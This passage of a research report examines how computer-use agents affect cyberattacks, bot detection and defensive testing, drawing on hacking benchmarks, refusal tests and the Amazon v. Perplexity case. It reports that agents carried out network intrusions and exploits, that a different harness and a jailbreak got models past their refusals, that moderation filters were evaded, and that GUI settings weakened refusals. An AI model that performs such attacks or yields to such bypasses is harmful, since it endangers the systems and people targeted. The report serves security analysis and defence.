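Six models attempted all 36 applications under three conditions: screenshots alone, screenshots and the accessibility tree, and numbered marks drawn on the controls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving four applications (11.1 per cent) with screenshots alone, four with the marks and three with the tree. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never solved more than two, while Claude Sonnet 4 and two open models solved none. In a separate run with a limit of 100 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved six (16.7 per cent).

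The type of observation made no statistically significant difference, and Ren and colleagues conclude that poor reasoning limited the agents more than poor perception. Their analysis of the agents' behaviour supports this well. Agents read clues pointing to hidden parts of a site but did not use them. They ran one scanner after another without studying the output, or abandoned a tool after a minor error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used security tools in about nine out of ten runs but solved almost nothing, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tools and made better use of what it found.

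The statistical test is weaker evidence. The success rates work out to seven of 216 runs with screenshots, seven of 216 with the tree and six of 216 with the marks. When agents fail 97 per cent of the time, the test could miss even a substantial benefit from a better view of the screen. All three conditions also included a screen, so the experiment could not isolate what the mouse and keyboard contributed.

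The models are also old now. The newest are from the first half of 2025, so the 12 per cent ceiling is a poor guide to current agents. The diagnosis is still more relevant than the scores. If planning was the main weakness, better general models should have become better hackers even if their clicking didn't improve.

### A network attack from the command line

*Code Agent Can Be an End-to-End System Hacker* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, introduced AdvCUA, a test in which every agent works through a terminal. Its simulated company network has three machines: an employee's workstation, an administration server and a web server. The attacker controls an agent on the workstation. Scripts, rather than another model, check whether each attack worked.

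AdvCUA has 140 tasks. Forty state only a malicious goal, and 74 also name a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods real intruders use. The remaining 26 are full attack chains, in which the agent starts with ordinary access to the workstation, gains higher privileges, obtains credentials, moves to another machine and does damage there.

On the full chains, Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 23.37 per cent for agents in a simple research harness. The commercial coding agent Cursor averaged 26.93 per cent in its command-line version and 34.62 per cent in its editor. These averages are not quite comparable, because the command-line figure averages results for one attempt and for five, while the editor figure averages two models' results for five attempts. On a single attempt, the best combinations of model and harness completed seven of the 26 chains. Given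 five attempts, GPT-4.1 completed 13.

So an agent can carry out an intrusion across several machines without a screen. But the test was unlikely to include any step that requires a graphical program. Luo and colleagues selected techniques that work on Ubuntu Linux inside lightweight containers. They left out screen agents because simulating a whole network with full virtual machines is expensive, and because shell commands can implement many of the techniques in the catalogue. AdvCUA therefore shows that some complete intrusions don't need a screen, but it doesn't measure how often real intrusions need one.

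Newer models do much better at attacks of this general kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of the model on simulated networks. The model completed the whole attack on an enterprise network in eight of ten attempts. It reached step 22 of 23 on a harder network that no model has yet solved.

### Exploits in 2026

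The clearest measurements of skill come from two benchmarks published in May 2026, both of which give the agent text tools. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw, a shell and file tools. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities. The lowest is reaching the faulty code, higher ones include crashing the program and reading out-of-bounds memory, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code.

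In the original tests, Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own command-line harness. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

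These percentages probably measure the share of available capabilities that a model demonstrates, averaged over the flaws, rather than the share of runs that produce a complete exploit. Anthropic reports the first measure, and its figure of 70 per cent for Opus 5 matches the one in OpenAI's table. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits in a calculated total of 410 runs, or about 24 per cent, so reading the 70 per cent score as an exploit rate would greatly overstate the danger. The two measures nearly agree at 100 per cent, because a perfect score requires arbitrary code execution on every flaw, though not necessarily in every run.

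Astra may also have learned about some of these flaws in training, since they were already public. To check, OpenAI built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent. During the same test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the perfect score, but not all of Astra's ability.

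*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader and covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret. A second agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one. With safeguards off and two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17.5 per cent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4 per cent). The study used only command-line agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

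OpenAI reports scores on *ExploitGym* of 42.4 per cent for Astra and 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are only roughly comparable with the scores from May, because laboratories have used different releases and time limits. Anthropic, for instance, used 869 flaws, with limits of two and six hours. Even so, the best models have clearly improved a great deal at exploiting flaws, and they achieved these scores without using a screen.

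Graphical control therefore adds little to an attacker's skill. A model that can break a browser's engine by reading source code and running a debugger gains nothing from seeing the browser's interface. Some web applications may be exceptions. Ren and colleagues argue that modern sites need an agent that can see, because their pages change as they load and spread one operation over several screens. This is plausible for some mistakes in a site's own rules, such as a shop that accepts the same discount twice. But an agent can also control a browser through code, so the need for a mouse and keyboard is unproven even here.

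Lee and Brumley ran the same models on the same flaws in different harnesses. They found that a vendor's own harness could save time and money but did not seem to be the main barrier to success. Researchers could use the same method to settle what graphical control adds, by running a current model on all 36 *HackWorld* applications, once with the desktop and once with only a shell and the same security tools. Neither study made that comparison.

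### Attackers without expertise

An agent might also supply skill to people who have none. Two studies from RAND, a research institute, are relevant here. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains in a test environment. Half of them had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

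AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals.

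A follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), removed most of the human work by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and could use a chatbot. Model usage for all the challenges cost under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person supervised only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

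The improvement is large, but it has two possible causes, because the models were newer and could also act for themselves instead of advising a person. A novice with a chatbot has to enter each command, recognise what went wrong and describe it to the model, and failing at any of these steps can end the attempt. Claude Code does all of this itself in a shell. Giving the model tools may well explain part of the improvement, but the result is no evidence that those tools had to include a screen.

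The follow-up also didn't have novices use the agent. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and inferred that an unskilled person could have done the same, which seems reasonable given how simple the prompts were. The targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can notice an attack and respond to it.

They think installing and running Claude Code is still an obstacle for some non-technical users, though a shrinking one. A friendlier desktop program could remove that obstacle, but it would change how the attacker instructs the agent, not how the agent acts on its target.

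### Steps that need a screen

Graphical control can still let an attacker operate more kinds of software, but none of these studies measured that benefit. Whether an attacker needs it depends on the software, as it does for a legitimate company. An intruder with the right credentials can use the command-line tools or APIs of major cloud services and databases, but an old claims system may have only a graphical interface.

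Attackers may have more reason than companies to operate software through its graphical interface. A thief with stolen logins for 300 companies might face dozens of different accounting programs and use each one only a few times. Writing a script for every program would cost more than the thefts were worth, but an agent that works through the screen could attempt all of them. A stolen login also gives access to the graphical interface, but may not provide an API credential.

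It is less clear whether agents could do this reliably. No benchmark described here measures theft through business software, so tests of ordinary office work have to serve as a guide. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0 per cent of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, the agent would complete all five about 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). That rate would be poor for an accounts department, but a thief might accept it because he loses little when an attempt fails and someone else has to repair the damage. However, each failure also gives the victim a chance to notice the attack.

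BeyondTrust's *Phantom Labs* describes how an agent with desktop tools could let attackers automate control of compromised machines while blending into normal activity.

The value of such an agent depends on how much the screen work was holding attackers back. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that human operators spend hours or days on the stages of an attack, and that some stages limit the pace of a whole campaign more than others. Suppose an operator spends g hours per target in programs that need a screen and o hours on everything else. If command-line agents take over a share a of the other work, and a screen agent then takes over a share b of the screen work, the screen agent reduces the remaining human time by

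bg / ((1 − a)o + g)

In an invented example, an attack takes an operator one hour of screen work (g) and nine hours of other work (o). A screen agent that does half of the screen work saves 5 per cent of the operator's time if people still do everything else. If command-line agents do nine-tenths of the other work, the same screen agent saves 26 per cent of the operator's remaining time. Better command-line agents therefore make graphical control more valuable, provided that the attack includes screen work. For the exploits in *ExploitBench*, g is zero, so a screen agent saves no time.

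The thief who wants only to change Harlow Timber's account number is at the opposite extreme. Nearly all of that work takes place on a screen, but it takes only a few minutes, so automation helps mainly if the thief has hundreds of victims. At that scale, other obstacles can limit the thief, such as second-person approval of bank changes or, in schemes that need many new accounts, bot detection.

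### Whether safeguards stop the agent

The exploit scores measure what models can do with their safeguards off, and ordinary customers don't get that access. At its launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra helped review and repair code but refused to write working exploits. Anthropic screens all Claude Opus 5 traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which can block the conversation. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often need help.

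These protections mainly target misuse of an agent's skill, such as writing exploit code, which has features a classifier can learn to recognise. Misuse of its reach could be harder to detect from its actions alone. Replacing a supplier's account number looks much the same whether the agent is working for a clerk or a thief, and the facts that distinguish them may never appear on the screen. Detection is easier if the user states a criminal purpose.

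Anthropic tests whether its models refuse malicious computer use. It gives them 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox with both graphical and command-line tools. The tasks involve surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. In a separate test, it gives Claude Code 61 malicious requests, ten times each, on subjects such as malware and attacks that overload a website.

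| Model | Malicious computer use refused | Malicious Claude Code requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 89.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 92.37% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | 89.42% |

Three of the four models refused less often in the computer-use test, but Opus 5 refused more often. The two tests contain different requests, so these differences are weak evidence of how screen control affects refusals. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards that a released product may have, so an attacker might get less help in practice. However, a real attacker can rephrase a refused request. The computer-use tasks also don't cover breaking into networks, which limits what we can learn from them about hacking.

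Some earlier evidence suggests that models refuse less reliably when they work through a graphical user interface (GUI). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings". Anthropic had found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only interactions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results. However, Anthropic compared GUI use with text-only interactions, not specifically with an agent using a shell. The Decoder attributes the problem to models not fully applying refusals learned in conversation when they use tools. If that is right, agents using a command line could have the same problem.

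In AdvCUA's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to begin any of the 26 full attack chains in a simple research harness, even with five attempts at each. Inside Cursor's editor, the same model completed eight of them within five attempts. The model had a terminal in both cases, so the harness alone seems to have made the difference.

Luo and colleagues measured refusals separately from success by recording how often an agent showed a clear intention to carry out the request. LLaMA 4 Maverick, an open model, attempted 92 per cent of the chains within five tries but completed only 27 per cent. For that model, lack of ability prevented many more attacks than refusal did. As models become more capable, preventing attacks will depend more on refusals.

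Filters that inspect requests gave incomplete protection. When Luo and colleagues tested the tasks that name an attack technique, 28.75 per cent got past LLaMA Guard 4 and 83.75 per cent got past OpenAI's moderation service. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's training, had mixed effects. One raised GPT-4.1's success on the full chains from 50 to about 96 per cent over five attempts in the research harness. The same jailbreak only made the malicious purpose more obvious when used on Claude Sonnet 4, which refused everything.

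### Recorded misuse

Laboratory tests can't show which tools attackers choose in practice. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Eighty per cent of these attackers had misused Claude Code, which works mainly through a shell. The most common use was developing malware, which 560 of the 832 did. Attackers also often wanted help hiding their code or disabling security software.

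Much less of the recorded activity took place inside a victim's network. Only 54 attackers used Claude to move from one compromised machine to another. Fewer than 12 used it with remote services such as RDP, SSH and SMB, of which only RDP normally provides a graphical desktop. If attackers had widely used click-and-type agents to operate other people's computers, that use should have appeared here, among other places.

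These figures can't rule out smaller-scale use. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, all held by customers of one company. The ATT&CK categories record what an attacker did, not whether the agent clicked or typed a command. Someone who built a screen agent on Anthropic's API would appear in the data as an API user, and Claude Code can also operate a Chrome browser. The low use of agents inside networks may mean that they were unsuited to the work or that the attackers never got that far.

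In the data, misuse became more serious while the command line was the usual tool. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise. There was no statistically significant difference in risk profile between attackers who used the API, the chat interface or coding agents. The most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in what they asked the model to do, especially in whether they used it for live work inside a network.

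The highest-rated case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers ran Claude Code on a Linux machine and connected it to existing security tools through the Model Context Protocol. The agent mapped the targets' systems, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials and used them to move through a victim's cloud environment. It also found internal administration portals, where graphical control might have been useful, but the reported operation ran on text tools. People chose the targets and directed the final download of stolen data. That download also used a command-line tool, so the attackers must have kept it under human control for some reason other than the agent's lack of graphical control.

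## When software can pass for a human user

Some online fraud requires no software flaw. To get 5,000 welcome vouchers from a shop, a thief must open 5,000 accounts, and the main obstacle is the shop's effort to keep out fake customers.

Websites usually care whether a visitor is human because it is a stand-in for things that are harder to check. A person can fill in only so many forms in an hour, which limits the number a site receives. A person with a name and a bank account can be held responsible for a false review or an unpaid order. Someone who ticks a box has at least had the chance to read the terms beside it. And a person may notice an advertisement and buy something, which is what the advertiser is paying for.

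A site can receive the same clicks from a click-and-type agent as from a person, but without the person's consent, attention or accountability. One operator can also run hundreds of sessions at once. An assistant can accept terms that its user never sees, although people rarely read terms either, so less consent is lost than it might seem. An advertisement may still influence an agent's choice, but the advertiser paid for a person's attention. Accountability varies most, since an assistant in its user's own account has an identifiable person behind it, while there may be no such person behind an account in a false name.

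Bots already produced an estimated 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024, according to a figure cited in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). Unlike a conventional scripted bot, an agent can use a site it has never visited. The paper lists ticket scalping, mass copying of content and trying stolen passwords among the abuses that agents could make worse. It does not measure any of these, so how much account abuse agents have added is unknown.

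### What bot detection relies on

The best-known test for automated visitors is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. Sites also look at browser and device traits, such as fonts, screen size and time zone, which together form a "fingerprint". The network address suggests whether a visitor is connecting from a home or a data centre. Sites consider how the visitor moves the pointer, types and scrolls, along with the account's age, purchases and past disputes.

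An agent running on the user's own computer is the hardest to identify from browser and network evidence, because it uses an ordinary browser and a home connection. Agents running in a provider's data centre are easier to recognise. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported a single installed font, and Manus did 96.6 per cent of its tasks on the same kind of Linux machine.

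Account history is harder to fake than mouse movement, because an agent that moves the mouse like a person still can't give a new account five years of purchases. It protects a site more against new fake accounts than against misuse of old ones, because an agent in a logged-in session benefits from the account's good record.

CAPTCHA puzzles are probably becoming less useful for telling humans from software. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tests agents on 20 types of puzzle, including sliders, counting and clicking on objects in a given order. Agents worked in a real browser, viewing screenshots and clicking or pressing keys until they finished. The best agents of May 2025 performed far below human level. Agents have since become much better at finding and operating on-screen controls, as their *OSWorld* scores show, so the May 2025 result is a poor guide to current agents.

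Even if no model could solve a puzzle, a correct answer would show at most that a person was there for the few seconds it took to solve. An assistant can pause while its user solves the puzzle, then carry on with the rest of the visit.

### How well detectors recognise agents

Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded visitors' browser traits and behaviour. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 trials of booking a flight, shopping or posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates supplied another 546 records. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the data to tell the seven agents and the humans apart, and tested it on the rest.

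The researchers report the results as F1 scores, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R) and a perfect score is 1. Precision, P, is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of real cases that it finds. They also trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the remaining one.

| Evidence | F1, all tasks in training | F1, one task left out |
|---|---|---|
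| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser traits did worst because three of the agents could look identical on the same computer. Behaviour was much more distinctive. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, while people's moved continuously. People also typed more slowly and less regularly than the agents. But the classifier had partly learned how each agent behaved on particular tasks, so its score dropped on unfamiliar tasks.

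The combined score held up better, though it may overstate the classifier's performance. The locally run agents used the same few computers throughout, and Wang and colleagues found that browser traits largely reflected the test environment, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the researchers' machines.

For many sites, mistaking a person for an agent is the most damaging error, and the study can't rule it out. The test portion contained about 109 human records. Even with no errors in 109 independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3/109, or 2.75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a site with a million human visits a day would wrongly challenge 27,500 of them. The records also weren't independent, because each student supplied several, and undergraduates don't represent all users. A blind customer who navigates by keyboard, for example,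 may produce no pointer movement.

Detection also takes time. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of evidence, but after about three with behaviour alone. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour alone might not reach peak accuracy until after the agent had placed the order.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* (2026) helps explain why agents are currently so easy to recognise. It reports that a detector using only two measures of mouse activity separated agents, conventional bots and people with an F1 score of 0.926. Of the visitors it labelled as agents, 99.4 per cent were agents. Using five measures raised the F1 score to 0.991. Automation tools generate a different stream of mouse events from a physical mouse, and the detector relied on this difference, which is unrelated to how the agents reasoned.

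These detectors therefore recognise the harness rather than the model. A more capable model would not necessarily be harder to detect, but an update to the harness could suddenly make a detector out of date. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents behave more like people.

### Three visitors who make the same clicks

Suppose three visitors use identical clicks to open accounts at an online shop, accept its terms and claim a $10 welcome voucher each. The first is an assistant that identifies itself as software and acts on instructions from its user, Nadia. The second is an assistant that acts on Omar's instructions but presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third is one of 5,000 such sessions run by a fraudster.

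A perfect agent detector would flag every agent that visited a shop's site, so the shop could not use it to identify which one was committing fraud. It would also miss a fraudster who paid people to do the clicking.

With Nadia's assistant, the shop already knows that it is dealing with software. The shop needs to check whether Nadia authorised this action, for instance by asking her to confirm the new account on her phone. If the message includes the terms, she can also consent to them herself. The shop can let the assistant browse freely and ask for confirmation only at steps that matter.

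Omar's assistant hides that it is an agent, but that alone doesn't make Omar a fraudster. Its provider may expect the shop to block agents that declare themselves. The shop can ask every new customer for the same confirmation, which works even if the shop never detects the agent. But the concealment still prevents the shop from giving advertisers an accurate count of human visitors or tracing a run of faulty orders to a particular agent product.

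A single session from the fraudster may look exactly like Omar's. The shop has to compare accounts, looking for shared payment cards and delivery addresses, or for hundreds of accounts that spend a voucher and never return. It can also make the scheme unprofitable. Let v be the value of a voucher, s the share of attempts that succeed, c the cost of running the agent for one attempt, and k the cost of anything scarce that the shop requires, such as a payment card it hasn't seen before. The fraud pays only while

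sv > c + k

If each attempt costs $1 to run and half succeed, a $10 voucher makes the fraud profitable until k, the added cost per attempt, reaches $4. These figures are invented, but the rule shows that a shop can stop this fraud without knowing who or what is clicking. However, honest customers face the same requirement, and some have no card.

Scripts could already open fake accounts, so graphical control adds most at small sites that weren't worth scripting.

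### Signed requests

Sites could give honest agents a reliable way to identify themselves instead of trying to catch every agent. Many agents already identify themselves with a user-agent string, a short label that a browser or bot sends with each request, but anyone can copy it. Network addresses on a published list are harder to fake, but cloud customers often share or exchange them.

The main proposal for something better is Web Bot Auth. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

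1. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs some details of the request. These must include the website's name or the page's full address, along with the times when the signature was created and will expire.
3. The software sends the signature together with the web address of the public key.
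4. The website fetches the key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own policy for that address, such as allowing the request, limiting the agent's rate or blocking it.

A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the request. The draft explicitly rejects treating this as proof of who operates the agent, though it is often described that way. To identify the operator, a website also needs to know who controls the address, which is fairly easy if a well-known company publishes the key at the standard location on its own domain. Even then, the signature identifies the company and not the customer, who could be Nadia or a fraudster. It also doesn't show that the user authorised the action or that the action is harmless.

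The signature may cover only the website's name. In that case, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Providers can tie a signature to one page and can also make it cover the content of a submitted form, but the draft doesn't require either, so a valid signature on an order might not cover what the agent ordered.

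The scheme is also harder to apply to screen agents because it signs web requests, not clicks. If Nadia and her assistant take turns in the same browser, the software has to determine which of them caused each request before signing it.

Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues say that four of their seven agents, including Comet, don't take part. A fraudster can also choose not to sign, or abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. Meunier and Major say that the scheme is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evasive. Signing would help the shop recognise Nadia's assistant but do little about the other two.

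### Privacy and gatekeeping

Signatures make an agent's visits easier to link. Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company, role or service and never a particular person, because websites could use a personal key to track its owner. Customers of a large provider can share its key, which makes them hard to tell apart. The scheme gives less privacy to someone who runs an agent from their own domain, because they don't share a key with a large group of users.

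Websites, or the companies that filter traffic for them, could become gatekeepers by admitting only agents on an approved list. The technical requirements favour newcomers, because a key and a web address cost much less than a dedicated block of network addresses. A small developer may still struggle to get onto thousands of separate lists, and a site that sells its own assistant has a reason to leave competitors off. The draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse, but it can't prevent them from doing so.

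Providers may also gain nothing by declaring their agents. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot. The other six agents completed their tasks. The researchers think Manus was probably blocked because it had identified itself. Cloudflare's paid products may do better, but providers have little reason to sign requests if undeclared agents get in. Sites could give them a reason by offering declared agents benefits such as higher limits or fewer puzzles.

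### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this problem in court since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a person and for refusing to stop when Amazon asked. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

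According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. So the dispute was partly about the value of having a person look at the page.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered those systems without authorisation after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the injunction on hold about a week later.

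The appeal depended on who "accesses" a website when an agent clicks. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

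On 4 August, the court ruled for Perplexity and vacated the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

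The ruling relied on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. In the court's view, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. Graphical control mattered legally here because it let Perplexity operate the site through the customer's own browser. The same reasoning might not protect an agent that runs in its provider's data centre and contacts the shop from there.

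The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before it. It left other claims open, including tort claims, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. Such claims would be awkward because the ruling partly aimed to protect those users.

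Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents' actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

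Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling doesn't oblige a site to let agents in, and Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

The appeal judges accepted that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so what those servers did could be decisive. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Comet visited their test website, and Cloudflare blocked some requests that came from Perplexity's servers rather than from the browser. The researchers classed those requests as unrelated to the task. The requests don't establish what happened at Amazon, but they show that an agent can run on the user's computer while its provider's servers contact the same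 site.

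## What graphical control adds to a defender's abilities

Suppose the company that buys from Harlow Timber learns that a thief has its clerk's password. The company must lock the thief out of every program the clerk uses, check whether anyone has altered a supplier's account number, and fix whatever weakness exposed the password. An agent gives the company a new defensive capability if it makes one of these tasks possible, or practical on a scale that the staff could not manage. But the benefit comes from graphical control only if the same model could not have done the task about as well with a shell and APIs.

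### Testing applications through their own interface

Scanners look for flaws in a web application by exploring it and sending it test input. They often look for cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. A scanner can test only the pages it reaches, and some pages appear only after a user has completed several steps in the right order. For example, a scanner may have to create a supplier with a valid tax number before it can reach the form for changing bank details. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated security testing, argues that tools limited to sending web requests can't reach many of the flaws that depend on the interface.

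*YURASCANNER* (Stafeev, Recktenwald et al., 2025) describes a scanner that uses a language model to work out what a site is for and carry out its workflows. The scanner passes each input field it finds to an existing XSS tester. In *YuraScanner*, a talk about the system, Pellegrino (2025) reports that it reached more of the 20 applications tested and found more XSS flaws than conventional tools. But conventional scanners already operate a site's interface, so the main addition was a model that understands workflows.

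*SpiderSapien* (2026) is better evidence that using the graphical interface itself helps. This scanner finds buttons and fields from signals that the browser presents to users, and it uses a language model only to fill in forms. It found 32 XSS flaws across seven of nine applications. Six other scanners together found 29, but in only three applications, and none found flaws in more than two. The wider coverage matters to a company that needs to find flaws in the one application it runs. Better form filling probably explains some of the improvement, and following the visible interface may explain much of the rest.

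A general screen agent may be a poor tester because, as *GUITester* (2026) notes, such agents are built to complete tasks, not to notice defects. For a fair comparison, the paper instructed the agents to think like test engineers and gave them a checklist that included unresponsive buttons and missing elements. Without such instructions, an agent might work around a broken button and not report it.

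Some proposals go beyond their evidence. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) proposes a system that would let staff describe browser tests in ordinary language and add security checks automatically. It reports that several repair strategies raise the reliability of the generated scripts from 55–65 per cent to 90–95 per cent. More reliable scripts are useful, but they don't necessarily find flaws.

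Testing through the screen can also give false reassurance. The accounting program might grey out the Edit button for junior clerks while its server still accepts edit requests from their accounts. A screen agent would report that the clerks can't change bank details, but an attacker could send the request directly to the server. A defender needs to test both the screen and the server.

### Opening suspected phishing pages

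When an employee reports a suspicious link, someone has to find out what the linked page does. Phishing sites may hide the harmful part behind a puzzle, a chat or a button, and some use bot detection to show scanners an error or a harmless page. In *TraceScope*, Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that investigates such pages as a victim would see them.

TraceScope opens the link in a disposable desktop and gives the agent a false identity and the text of the original message. The agent clicks, scrolls and enters invented details while other software records the screen and network traffic. A second agent then checks the recording against a list of known attack techniques and must cite evidence for each finding. The second agent never visits the live page, so analysts can repeat its assessment after the site disappears. The first agent must still read hostile pages, so it is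 exposed to hijacking.

On 708 live addresses, 241 of them phishing, TraceScope had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.78. PhishVLM, the best of three older classifiers, had a recall of 0.25. The classifiers worked from the address, the page's code and one screenshot.

A breakdown of 118 phishing pages suggests that clicking does not explain the difference. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

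| Type of phishing page | Pages | TraceScope found | PhishVLM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a known brand | 76 | 56 | 24 |
| Has little or no branding | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Seeks a crypto wallet or personal data instead of a password | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Hides behind a puzzle or similar barrier | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Reveals its purpose through a chat or series of clicks | 2 | 1 | 0 |

TraceScope found 52 more pages than PhishVLM, but only two of them were in the last two rows, where interaction was essential. Clicking may have helped with other pages, such as those that ask visitors to connect a wallet. But much of the gain could have come from newer models that judge a page better. Giving TraceScope's own models a single screenshot would help show how much clicking contributed.

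The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 60-second limit and made some basic mistakes with puzzles. It read a minus sign as a plus and answered "7 + 7" with "77". A newer model might avoid these errors, but some sites kept presenting new puzzles even after correct answers.

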